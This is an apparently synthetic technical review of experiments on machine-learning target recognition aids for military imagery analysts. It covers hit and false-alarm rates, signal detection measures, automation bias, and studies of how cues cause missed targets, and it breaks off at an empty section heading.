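# Experiments with machine-learning target recognition aids for imagery and video analysts

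## How search aids for imagery work and how their effect is measured

A search aid for imagery is software that marks possible targets in pictures from aircraft, satellites and drones. A person checks the marks and the rest of the picture, then makes the final decision. The target is usually a military vehicle, but it can also be a ship, a missile launcher, a buried bomb or someone lost at sea. Engineers call the underlying technology automatic target recognition (ATR), which finds and classifies targets in sensor data. When a person checks the output, they call it aided or assisted target recognition (AiTR). In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) gives the last stage of a missile's flight as an example of ATR that no person checks.

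Analysts have wanted such software since the Cold War, when American photo interpreters had more satellite film than they could look at. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes the recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle because a change of weather, lighting or terrain could disrupt them. The Pentagon's Project Maven began applying neural networks to drone video in 2017, but Pierson reports that American analysts still do much of their scanning by hand.

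Analysts can make mistakes even with an accurate aid, because they can ignore correct marks, accept wrong ones, or stop looking where there is no mark. Since about 1980, researchers have therefore given aids to human searchers and measured the combined performance of person and aid.

### The search task and the imagery

Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, interviewed two image analysts who worked aboard JSTARS, a US Air Force radar surveillance aircraft, and broke their job into steps. The analyst retrieves an image file, judges whether its quality is good enough, adjusts brightness and contrast, zooms, searches, and identifies the objects in the scene. The analyst then works out the coordinates of any target and passes them to a fighter crew or people on the ground. An aid mostly helps with searching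 and identifying.

People miss many targets when they search without an aid. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021) showed satellite images to 417 paid online workers and asked them to click on every object of a given type, such as a helicopter or a storage tank. The workers found 68% of the targets, and 34% of their clicks landed on something else. Small targets were harder to find. Trained analysts would presumably do better, but the results give some idea of how much an aid could help.

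Four kinds of imagery recur in the experiments, and each is hard in its own way.

Electro-optical imagery usually means images from cameras that record visible light. It looks familiar except for the viewpoint. From overhead, a truck looks like a small rectangle, and a dark truck can disappear into a shadow.

Infrared imagery records heat, so it works at night. But the same vehicle looks different by day and by night, in summer and in winter, after rain, and after its engine has been running. Some parts may stand out while others match the temperature of the ground, so the searcher sees only fragments of an outline.

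Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radar echoes from many points along a flight path into one detailed image. It works in darkness and through cloud, but the image shows how strongly things reflect radar, and a vehicle appears as a few bright spots. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten operators searched 1,560 simulated SAR images for a mobile missile launcher. They were worse at distinguishing the launcher from the background when it pointed straight towards or away from the radar than when it stood side-on or at an angle. They also did worse in heavy clutter, meaning background that hides a target or resembles one.

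Drone video adds movement, which can give a target away, and it adds volume. One camera produces dozens of frames a second for hours.

The aid and the person using it do not always receive the same imagery. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of software that receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the person watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits. The software can therefore mark something based on detail that is not shown on the person's screen.

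### From pixels to a cue

Most aids first clean up the image, for instance by removing noise and correcting dead pixels. A fast stage then picks out candidate regions, and a slower stage scores each one by how much it resembles a target. Candidates that score above a threshold get a cue, which is a mark on the display, usually a box.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an aid whose first component was a constant-false-alarm-rate detector. This type of detector measures how far each pixel stands out from its surroundings, on a scale that lets the engineer hold the expected rate of false alarms steady as the background changes. A second component applied a threshold to these values and grouped the remaining pixels into regions. A third was meant to separate vehicles from clutter, but the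 training images it needed were unavailable, so the experimenters took their cues from the second. It produced between 0 and 51 regions per image. See and colleagues kept the four strongest and drew a white box around each on a green radar picture.

Some aids display more than a box. In the JSTARS study by Riegler and colleagues, operators also saw a label such as "TEL UP", for a launcher with its missile raised, and could open a window showing the probability the software assigned to the object.

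Someone has to choose the threshold, and lowering it cues more real targets but also more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of targets cued against the rate of false alarms for every possible threshold. A better aid has a curve that lies higher and further to the left. Each curve describes one aid on one set of images, and Ratches calls this dependence on the images the bane of the technology. A new background, season or type of target can produce a different curve, and a threshold that worked in testing may then show the analyst far too many boxes.

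Hand-built recognisers and trained detectors score image regions differently. In a hand-built recogniser, an engineer chooses what evidence the score is based on. The software might measure a region's length, contrast and edge straightness, or check how well stored outlines of a tank fit it. When the recogniser marks a boulder as a target, the engineer can usually trace the mistake to a measurement, and an analyst can often guess the cause, such as the boulder being the same length as a target.

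In the rest of this report, "detector" means a neural network trained on labelled images. People first draw boxes around the targets in thousands of pictures and label each box. Rhodes and colleagues drew on a public collection of 2,806 satellite images with 15 classes of object for their experiment. During training, the network produces its own boxes, class labels and scores. A program measures how far these are from the human boxes and labels, then reduces the difference by making small changes to millions of the network's internal numbers. The network learns what a truck looks like only from the training images, which is why Pierson stresses the need for negative examples, pictures of things that are not targets, as well as positive ones. The finished detector still produces scores, and a person still has to choose a threshold, but its mistakes can no longer be traced to a particular measurement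 and may not resemble the mistakes a person would make.

### Counting what the aid gets right and wrong

If an image is divided into tiles, each tile either contains a target or is empty, and the aid either cues it or does not. This gives four possible outcomes. A cue on a target is a correct cue, and a cue on an empty tile is a false cue. A target without a cue is an unmarked target, and an empty tile without a cue is a correct silence.

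An aid's hit rate is the share of targets that it cues, and its false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that it cues. For example, an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4% might search 1,000 tiles, 50 of which contain a target.

| | Cue | No cue |
|---|---|---|
| Target present (50 tiles) | 45 correct cues | 5 unmarked targets |
| No target (950 tiles) | 38 false cues | 912 correct silences |

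With a false-alarm rate of 4%, 38 of the 83 cues are wrong because empty tiles far outnumber targets. With 10 targets in the 1,000 tiles, the same aid would make 9 correct cues and about 40 false ones. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of cases with a target well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

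The tiles are a convenience, because nobody can say how many places in a real image could have held a target but did not. For that reason, Rhodes and colleagues did not count the places where an aid correctly raised no alarm. Engineers often report false alarms per square kilometre, per frame or per square degree of view instead. In video, one rock can trigger 30 false alarms a second, and the tester must decide whether to count them as one error or 30. Very low rates are also hard to verify. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would mean checking an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

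The same two rates describe a person's answers, with "reports a target" in place of "cues". Neither means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by reporting a target everywhere. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, turns the pair into two more useful numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone tells targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, measures how readily they report one:

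d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means guessing. A positive c means caution about saying "target", and a negative c means a readiness to say it. The aid in the example has a d′ of about 3.0 and a c of about 0.2. (See and colleagues print both formulas with the signs of z reversed, which gives the same results if z is measured from the other end of the curve.)

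Suppose a searcher working alone has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that with cues these rise to 85% and 13%. The value of d′ is about 2.2 in both cases, while c drops from 0.56 to 0.05, so the cues have made the searcher more willing to report targets but no better at recognising them. That may be worthwhile if a miss does far more harm than a false report, but the experimenter should know whether cues have improved recognition or only increased reporting.

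The value of d′ depends on the task, which limits comparisons between studies. Every image in the 1997 radar experiment contained the launcher, and the participants only had to say where it was, so See and colleagues took d′ from tables for a choice among three vehicles. Their values are not directly comparable with those from experiments in which the target may be absent.

### What the person and the aid find together

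A target can reach the final report by two routes. Either the aid cues it and the person confirms the cue, or the aid leaves it unmarked and the person finds it anyway. So

team hit rate = h·a + (1 − h)·u

where h is the aid's hit rate, a is the share of correct cues that the person confirms, and u is the share of unmarked targets that the person finds. Let the person in the example confirm 95% of correct cues and find 40% of unmarked targets. The team hit rate is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%.

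That is slightly worse than the aid's own 90%, because the person finds 2 of the 5 unmarked targets but wrongly dismisses, on average, 2.25 of the 45 correct cues. In this example the person helps by rejecting false cues, which the hit rate does not measure. A matching formula gives the team's false-alarm rate as f·b + (1 − f)·v, where f is the aid's false-alarm rate, b the share of false cues that the person accepts, and v the share of uncued empty tiles that the person reports by mistake. If the person accepts a fifth of the false cues and wrongly reports 1% of the uncued empty tiles, the team makes about 17 false reports, compared with 38 for the aid alone.

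The quantity to watch is u. A person who trusts the aid may glance at the boxes and skip the rest, and u falls. With a held at 0.95, the cost depends heavily on how good the aid is:

| Share of unmarked targets found (u) | Team hit rate, aid with 90% hit rate | Team hit rate, aid with 60% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 89% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 73% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 65% |
| 0% | 85.5% | 57% |

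If the person finds 80% of targets when working alone, the team will beat that figure with the better aid even if the person never looks outside the boxes. With the weaker aid, the person must still find more than 57.5% of the unmarked targets, or the team will do worse than the person did alone.

There are two reasons to expect u to fall even when an analyst is trying. In the example, one tile in 20 holds a target before the aid is used, but only 5 of the 917 tiles it leaves uncued do, or about one in 183. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is the low-prevalence effect that Caruso and colleagues analysed across many experiments. The uncued area is also most of the picture, and *Confidence in incomplete visual search* describes an experiment in which hit rates fell as the search area grew, while false-alarm rates hardly changed.

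Psychologists use the term automation bias for giving an aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants. In the formulas, it appears as a low u, a high b, or both. But a low u is weak evidence of automation bias, because the unmarked targets may be hard to see. If u is 40% and people working alone find 50% of the same targets, the aid has lowered detection of unmarked targets by 10 percentage points. The other 50 points of the shortfall from 100% have nothing to do with trust in the aid.

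### Simulated and working aids

To measure the aid's own contribution, an experimenter therefore has to hold everything else constant: the images, the people, their training, and what they have learned from earlier trials. How easy this is depends on where the aid's errors come from.

With a simulated aid, the experimenter decides in advance which targets get a cue and where the false cues go. In a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, described by See and colleagues, the aid's hit rate was always 90% and its false-alarm rate was either 10% or 40%. Any difference between those two conditions must come from the false cues. The experimenter can also choose the unmarked targets at random, so that they are no harder on average than the marked ones.

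A working algorithm fails more often on some images than on others. Weber (2005), in *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection in nonurban forward-looking infrared*, tested people and a detection algorithm on the same infrared images of ground targets. The algorithm found mostly the same targets as the people did, but with many more false alarms. This result illustrates error overlap, the degree to which a person and an aid fail on the same images. When error overlap is high, comparing images that the aid got right with images that it got wrong largely amounts to comparing easy images with hard ones.

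The 1997 radar experiment by See and colleagues produced a confusing result. Twelve volunteers from an air force base took part. None had used radar operationally, though nine had been in similar studies. They saw 180 images with cues from a working algorithm and the same 180 without, and half the volunteers saw the cued set first. That design is sound, but See and colleagues then sorted the cued images by what the algorithm had marked. On open ground, people located the launcher 95% of the time without cues, 100% of the time when all four cues were false, and 86% of the time when the launcher and both of the other vehicles had cues. It is much more likely that the algorithm happened to fail on open-ground images that people find easy than that false cues helped people and correct cues hurt them.

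Along a line of trees, the pattern was reversed. People scored 80% unaided, 61% when every cue was false and 96% when all three vehicles had cues. The false cues may have lowered scores, but differences between the images confound this comparison too. See and colleagues could have avoided the problem, because they had the same people's unaided answers to the images on which the algorithm failed, but they used the average over all the unaided images at each site as the baseline.

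An experimenter also cannot simply measure how hard each image is and correct for it. Ratches notes that no reliable measure of clutter exists. *Definitions and Performance Measures* explains that one is hard to develop because software that could measure how closely a background resembles targets would have to tell the two apart, which would make it a target recogniser itself. The dependable way to gauge how hard the images are for people is to have other people search them without cues.

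Simulated aids can also make people seem better at catching an aid's errors than they would be with a real one. A simulation that places errors at random may put a false cue on a patch of grass, where it is easy to dismiss, or leave a target in plain view unmarked. A working aid puts its false cues on things that look like targets, at least to the software. The risk is greater when the simulation stands in for a neural detector, because random draws don't reproduce the structure of its errors. Tests of working aids with working analysts would complement simulation, but they are harder to arrange. *Assessment of machine-assisted target detection* (Klausmann, Peinspipp-Byma and colleagues, 1999) reports one with more than 40 military photo interpreters and over 100 real images.

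## How accurate an aid must be before it helps: experiments from 1980 to 1997

Between 1980 and 1997, several teams varied how often an aid was right and measured how well people did with it. They hoped to specify a minimum hit rate and a maximum number of false cues per image for engineers. See and colleagues reviewed these experiments when they published their own radar study in 1997. Most details of the older work given here come from that review, not the original papers, and the review does not say whether the participants were working analysts.

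### False cues per image

In 1980, Fulkerson asked observers to search SAR images for one kind of target at a time, such as a missile site or a convoy. The aid always cued the real target and added one, four or eight false cues. With one false cue, observers were faster and more accurate than without an aid. With four or eight, they did not improve significantly.

Fulkerson nevertheless concluded that people can tolerate up to four false cues, because results with four did not differ significantly from results with one. But they did not differ significantly from unaided results either, so performance with four false cues could have been close to either. Participants complained in a questionnaire that more than four false cues were distracting, but also that very few were disconcerting.

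Because the aid marked every target, observers who noticed this could ignore the rest of the picture and choose among two, five or nine marked places. Guessing at random among these would succeed 50%, 20% or 11% of the time. Fulkerson's experiment therefore measured how much sorting through false cues hurt performance, but it could not show whether cues make people overlook unmarked targets.

Jauer, Quinn and colleagues found a stricter requirement in 1986, in a simulation of aircraft radar systems. Operators designated the correct target with a probability of 0.67 both when they worked alone and when the aid made three false cues per image. The probability was 0.90 with one false cue and 0.93 with none, which was not a significant difference. Jauer and colleagues advised designers to aim for at most one false cue per image. The simulated systems ranged from manual search at low resolution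 to aided search at higher resolution, so the higher resolution may explain part of the gain over unaided search.

In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) studied how well an aid had to perform for users to consider it worth having. They laid symbols over infrared images to imitate an aid's output, and combined hit rates of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with four densities of false cues. Observers saw 30 images for each of the 16 combinations. The observers rated the aid's tactical value, then compared its cues with an image showing the targets' true locations.

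Observers rated no combination of hit rate and false cues much above 60 out of 100. Only two scored above 50, with hit rates of 70% and 90% and at most one false cue per image. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues reduced the false cues further, but the ratings did not improve. Once false cues were that rare, observers gave more credit for a higher hit rate.

These opinions about an aid may not predict how many targets people would find with it. Fulkerson's participants felt most comfortable with a moderate number of false cues, but they improved significantly only when there was just one.

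### Aids that name the target

In three experiments, the aid identified ships instead of finding them. Participants looked at an infrared image of a ship from one of seven classes, and the aid recommended a class. In the first experiment, by Weisgerber and Savage in 1990, participants could reject the recommendation and choose another class. They identified 126 images alone and 126 with an aid that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They scored higher with the aid at every level of accuracy and at every distance, and gained most when it was right 90% of the time.

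In 1991, Kibbe and Weisgerber repeated the task with time limits of two to eight seconds. The limits did not affect accuracy, and only the 70% and 90% aids produced a significant gain over unaided work. In the same year, Adams distorted the images to three different degrees and set the aid's accuracy at 60% or 90%. Both aids helped, and the largest gain came from using the 90% aid on badly distorted images.

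An aid that is wrong half the time can still be useful. With seven classes, a random guess is right only 14% of the time, so a recommendation that is right 50% of the time carries a lot of information. The aid should help most when the ship is so distant or blurred that a person can only narrow the choice to two or three classes.

A wrong name also does less harm than a missing cue, because the participant is already looking at the ship. If an aid finds only half the targets in a wide scene, its cues may draw attention away from the other half. An accuracy of 50% in naming ships is therefore not comparable to a hit rate of 50% in finding targets.

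Entin, Entin and Serfaty combined the two tasks in 1996. Their scenes contained seven to ten black silhouettes on a distorted white background, and on average half of the silhouettes were targets. The aid put a square on each object it classified as a target. Its hit rate was 90%, and its false-alarm rate was 10% in one version and 40% in the other. Participants did better with either version than alone, and best with the 10% version.

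In scenes like these, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces about one false cue in every two or three scenes, and a rate of 40% produces one or two per scene. Both counts are well below Fulkerson's limit of four, but the difference still affected performance. The proportion of cues that are wrong may be a better guide than the count. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, about 10% of cues are wrong in the better version and 31% in the worse one.

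Participants could also ask the aid for more information about an object. One version showed the closest match among the known targets, another added a confidence rating, and another listed the three closest matches in order. The list of three gave the best results when the aid made few false cues and the worst when it made many. The list may have made it easier for participants to find a target that looked like a wrongly marked object. Most participants said they would prefer a single match with a confidence rating when short of time.

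People's expectations also affect how readily they report a target. *Situation awareness and human performance in target recognition* (Entin, Entin and colleagues, 1995) describes a pilot experiment that varied the military situation given as context. Participants made more false reports when they expected many enemy targets. A screen full of cues might create the same expectation, but the experiment did not test that.

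### A working aid on radar images

Unlike most of their predecessors, See and colleagues used cues from a real algorithm. Their images came from 1995 test flights over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, made with an improved version of the F-15E fighter's radar. The target was a genuine 13-metre Soviet Scud launcher. A 9-metre German truck that resembled the launcher in several ways stood beside it, along with a smaller communications van. In the images, the launcher was only about ten pixels long and the truck about seven.

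The researchers used three sites. One was open ground with grass and sandy soil. At another, the vehicles stood on a road beside a line of tall trees. The hardest had bushes and short pines scattered around the vehicles, and this vegetation produced many bright spots and shadows on the radar.

The cues came from the constant-false-alarm-rate detector described earlier. See and colleagues limited them to four per image because the older studies suggested people would not tolerate more than four false cues. The 12 volunteers could switch the cue boxes on and off and could choose a location outside them. They clicked on what they thought was the launcher, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

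Accuracy was 79% and average sensitivity was 1.8, both with and without cues. Correct answers took 5.5 seconds with cues and 5.4 without. Only confidence changed significantly overall, from 4.1 to 4.4.

See and colleagues then divided the cued images into three equal groups. In one group all four boxes were on the background, in another the launcher and the truck had boxes, and in the third all three vehicles had boxes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each site.

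| | Open ground | Line of trees | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| All four cues on background | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck cued | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles cued | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |
| All cued images together | 94 | 83 | 62 | 79 |

They concluded that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid, and repeated this in a conference paper, *Aided and unaided operator performance with synthetic aperture radar imagery* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1998). Their evidence is the drop from 79% to 71%, but as with the results for single sites discussed earlier, harder images could have caused the drop instead of false cues.

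The bottom row of the table is a partial check on whether the cues affected accuracy. At each site, the three groups together contain the same images that people saw without cues. If the cues had no effect, the two averages should match, and they nearly do: 94% and 95% on open ground, 83% and 80% by the trees, and 62% and 63% among the pines. For See and colleagues to be right, the harm from false cues and the help from correct ones would have to cancel out at all three sites. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the cues had little effect and some groups of images were harder than others.

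The difference between 79% and 71% was statistically significant, but the analysis allowed only for variation among the 12 observers. The result is therefore some evidence that other people would also do worse on these pictures, but much weaker evidence that the false cues were the cause or that the same would happen with other pictures.

The 180 cued trials used only 87 original images, 11 of which also appeared in mirror image. Many pictures must therefore have appeared more than once. On average, each group of 20 trials at a site would have contained about 11 different pictures, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could shift the group's score.

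This probably explains the strange result on open ground, where all 12 observers got all 20 trials right when every box was in the wrong place. The observers had learned to look for a long object in a group of three bright returns, whereas the detector ranked places by how much their pixels stood out. A picture could therefore show the launcher clearly to a person and still contain several patches of ground that the detector ranked higher.

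The number of false cues does not explain the pattern either. Three of the four cues were false when the launcher and the truck had boxes, since the truck was not the target, and also when all three vehicles had boxes. Yet people scored 80% in one case and 88% in the other. See and colleagues suggest that people trust an aid more when it marks vehicles instead of bushes. Three boxes close together may instead have shown people where the group of vehicles was. Differences between the images could also explain the difference in scores.

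### Confidence without accuracy

The rise in confidence is better supported than the effect of false cues because it comes from comparing the same images with and without boxes. Confidence rose most among the scattered pines, where the average went from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. On open ground, where people were already sure of themselves, confidence hardly changed.

Separate groups at the pine site could be about equally accurate but differ widely in confidence. When all the boxes were on the background, people were right 51% of the time and rated their confidence at 2.5. When the launcher and the truck had boxes, people were right 53% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.3. These people may have noticed that two boxes contained vehicles and then chosen the wrong vehicle about half the time. If so, the boxes made them surer that they were looking in the right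 place but didn't help them tell a launcher from a truck.

See and colleagues regard the extra confidence as a benefit, arguing that operators need to stay confident in difficult conditions. This is hard to accept when accuracy has not improved. An analyst who passes coordinates to a fighter crew may also say how sure the identification is, and the crew will be misled if the analyst has become more confident but no more accurate. An analyst who had doubts might instead ask for another image.

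A sharper image may help operators more than the aid's boxes do. In the 1998 experiment with simulated SAR images, See and colleagues compared resolutions of 4 feet and 2 feet, and the ten operators were faster and more confident at 2 feet. In an unaided study the year before, the same group had found that people located targets better when the radar's resolution improved from 8.5 feet to 4 feet.

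The same experiment hints at which false cues matter, although it varied the number of possible lookalikes in the scene rather than an aid's cues. The researchers used zero to four cargo trucks as the lookalikes. The number of trucks had no effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity or confidence, though operators took longer when there were two or three. See and colleagues thought the trucks' radar returns might have been too different from the launcher's to confuse anyone. If false cues have similar effects, those on objects that are easy to rule out will mainly slow operators down, while those on close lookalikes are more likely to cause mistakes.

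### Putting people and recognisers on one scale

An aid should be most useful where it detects targets better than the person does, so the Air Force also wanted to compare the two directly. In 1993 it fitted a prototype recogniser to the infrared targeting pod of an F-16 fighter. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes 29 flights, each with two passes in which the pilot searched alone and two in which the pilot used the aid. On the aided passes, pilots had to follow the aid's recommendations exactly, so the trial did not show what they would do if they could overrule it. The detailed results are classified, but Turner mentions an impression that pilots found far fewer targets at long range, where the recogniser seemed to do well.

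The Air Force then tested recognisers from three contractors on video recorded during the flights. The evaluators counted false alarms instead of calculating a rate. They ranked each recogniser's marks by its confidence in them and, starting with the most confident, drew a curve that moved up a step for each correct mark and right for each false one. The curve showed what share of the targets the recogniser found at each number of false alarms per report.

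Turner applied the same method to 12 people, who watched the infrared video and rated their confidence in the targets they reported. Turner calculated a version of d′ for each person and found that the two measures increased together almost linearly, so the engineers' curve could be used for people too. The participants' performance fell as the distance to the target increased, and it fell more in the humid air of Florida than in the dry air of Edwards Air Force Base in California.

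Turner left the comparison with the three recognisers to later work, but the results still give reason to doubt that any single level of accuracy makes an aid worthwhile. A recogniser that adds nothing at two kilometres might help a great deal at eight if its performance falls more slowly with distance than a person's.

### The rule of thumb

After reviewing the older experiments, See and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that people do best with an aid that cues at least 70% of the targets and makes no more than four false cues per image. If the aid cues 50% of the targets, or makes more than four false cues per image, people tend to do no better than they would alone.

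Support for the rule's 70% figure comes mainly from the opinions that Becker and colleagues collected and from Kibbe and Weisgerber's work on naming ships. Weisgerber and Savage's results conflict with that figure, since their participants scored higher with an aid that was right only half the time. The limit of four false cues comes from Fulkerson's inconclusive comparison, and Jauer and colleagues found no benefit with three. None of these researchers varied both the hit rate and the number of false cues and measured how many targets people found.

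See and colleagues used the rule to explain why their own aid failed to improve accuracy. They attributed the failure to its hit rate, which was only 67%. But their choice of images set that rate. They took equal numbers from the three groups, so the launcher had a box in exactly two-thirds of the images. The rule is also too rough for a shortfall of three percentage points to explain much.

Counting false cues per image also has a practical drawback, because images cover very different areas. Each radar image in the 1997 experiment showed ground about 600 metres across. Four false cues per image would amount to roughly 11 per square kilometre, or more than 1,000 in a search of 100 square kilometres, so an aid could satisfy the rule and still be useless for searching a large area.

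The evidence for one false cue or fewer per image is more consistent. Fulkerson and Jauer both found a clear gain at that level, and Becker's observers rated it highest. Every image in Fulkerson's experiment contained a target, so with one false cue per image, half of the cues were correct. With four false cues, only a fifth were correct, and the benefit was in doubt. Targets are much rarer in real searches, and nobody in this period tested whether an aid that averages one false cue per image would still help under those conditions.

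The experiments' results differ most on speed. Fulkerson's observers were faster with one false cue. Kibbe and Weisgerber's best aid saved only 0.3 seconds over unaided work, which was not a significant gain. In 1997, Entin and Entin repeated the silhouette task with the aid that gave a match and a confidence rating. People were more accurate but took about 25% longer. De Maio and Becker report in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* that aided systems reduced the time a simulated scout helicopter was exposed while its crew looked for targets.

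Much of this disagreement probably arises because the aids took over different amounts of work. In the helicopter simulation, aviators using the manual system had to scan the area, locate and classify the targets, and build a list to hand over. The aided systems detected and classified the targets automatically, leaving aviators much less to do. Entin and Entin's aid gave people extra information to call up and read, which See and colleagues suggest caused the delay.

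The 1997 radar results fit this explanation. Among the pines, people took 8.4 seconds to find the launcher without cues and 7.6 seconds with them. On open ground, they took 3.2 seconds without cues and 4.3 seconds with them, presumably because there was little searching to save and they had four boxes to check.

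## Targets the aid leaves unmarked

Most of the early experiments measured what people did with an aid's marks. Fulkerson's aid marked every target, and the experiments with ship-naming aids didn't require any searching. In real imagery, an aid leaves some targets unmarked, and its marks on other things can make an analyst less likely to find those targets.

### How a cue can cause a miss

A box draws the analyst's attention to one part of the picture, as intended. While the analyst examines that part, nobody is examining the rest, and in video an unmarked target may leave the screen. Psychologists call this focus on one part attentional narrowing, or tunnelling.

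A cue can also lead operators to stop searching early. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, suggest that operators may stop because they feel the job is done once they have found a target, or because they assume the aid has already marked every target.

People may also assume that an image without cues contains no targets. With a good aid they are usually right, which is probably how the habit forms. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, point to a parallel in mammography, where viewers are very likely to miss a cancer that the software leaves unmarked.

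In all these cases the person never looks at the target. People also miss targets they do look at, because they fail to recognise them. Persuading analysts to search more thoroughly may help if they are skipping parts of the image, but it won't help much if they are looking straight at a truck and mistaking it for a shadow.

Eye-tracking can show whether a person's gaze reached the target. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine Collaborative Search*, Deza (2019) recorded gaze while people searched with a trained detector. Experimenters without an eye-tracker must rely on response times. A quick wrong answer suggests that the person didn't search, while a slow one suggests that they searched and missed the target but can't show whether they looked at it.

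### Unexpected targets

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested whether a cue to one target could make people overlook a more important one. Eight civilians and eight military personnel stood in a virtual-reality room that surrounded them with 270 degrees of hilly terrain. They searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines while monitoring information on a simulated helmet display. For half the targets, an arrow showed the target's direction and turned into an aiming mark once the target came into view.

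Some scenes also contained a nuclear device. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over reporting anything else, but they did not expect to see it in any given scene. They were more likely to find the targets they expected, regardless of priority. Cues helped them find those targets but drew their attention away from the device.

Participants were worse at detecting the device when a cue pointed to something else, which is evidence against the cues. The low detection of the device is not enough evidence by itself, because people easily miss rare objects even without an aid. Participants also found the device more often when the aiming mark lay over the target in the landscape than when it stayed in the centre of the display.

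In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens then varied how often the cues were right. Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. The less reliable cues helped less but caused less tunnelling. Yeh's *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) likewise reports that when the cues were only partly reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object.

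More realistic terrain made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. This is evidence against the idea that tunnelling is a side effect of crude laboratory graphics.

Cues may also cause misses by cluttering the scene. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared a helmet display that laid information over the scene with a handheld display. The overlay spares people from looking down, but it covers part of what they are searching. An analyst at a desk has much the same problem, since the boxes lie on top of the imagery.

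These experiments are old, but the situation they created is still common. A detector trained to find tanks and trucks will not mark other kinds of objects, however important they are.

### Letter search with simulated boxes

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security administration, have run the largest set of experiments on this problem. Their interest came from nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are using civilian nuclear technology peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards department has asked that some machine-learning tools miss no targets, according to *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues. No one can guarantee that, so the Sandia team studied what users do when a tool fails.

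Matzen and colleagues ran five experiments with paid online workers. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly centred, and the other letters had off-centre crossbars, so they looked a little like an L. Participants said whether the target was present in each of 120 images, 72 of which contained it. They received no feedback.

Without an aid, 37 participants answered 80% of the images correctly. They found about 74% of the targets.

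In the other four experiments, the workers also saw blue boxes. Matzen and colleagues placed the boxes themselves to simulate an aid, but told the workers that the boxes came from a machine-learning algorithm and might sometimes be wrong. The simulated aid could make three kinds of error: leave a T unmarked, box an L in an image with no T, or box an L and leave the T unmarked in the same image.

The second experiment used 208 workers with a "master" rating, which the recruitment website gives to people who consistently do good work. Each worker's aid was right on between 50% and 95% of the images, and its errors were divided equally among the three kinds. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the numbers of images and errors.

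| Aid's accuracy | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy from obeying the boxes | Share of unboxed images with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% | 42% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% | 33% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% | 17% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% | 8% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | 4% |

"Obeying the boxes" means answering "present" when there is a box and "absent" when there is none. This scores higher than the aid itself because "present" is still the right answer when the aid boxes an L and misses a T. Participants scored 20 percentage points higher than they would have by obeying the worst aid, but no higher than they would have by obeying the best one.

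Participants found 66% of the unmarked targets with the 70% aid, 67% with the 80% aid and 52% with the 90% aid. On images with only a false cue, they were right 94%, 97% and 89% of the time. When the aid boxed an L and left a T unmarked, participants answered correctly less than 70% of the time on average at every level of aid accuracy.

On the images with both errors, anyone who trusted the box would have given the right answer. Participants who answered wrongly must therefore have looked in the box, seen an L and then failed to find the T. They may have searched for it unsuccessfully or stopped after rejecting the box.

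Compared with the 74% that people found unaided, the aids lowered detection of unmarked targets by about 8, 7 and 22 percentage points. The true reductions may be larger, since master workers would probably have found more than 74% on their own. But each person who used the 90% aid saw only four images with an unmarked target and no box. Matzen and colleagues conclude that participants in this experiment missed unmarked targets about equally often at every level of aid accuracy. They found a clearer effect on false cues, which people caught less often with the 95% aid than with the 50% aid.

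### Why a poor aid still helped

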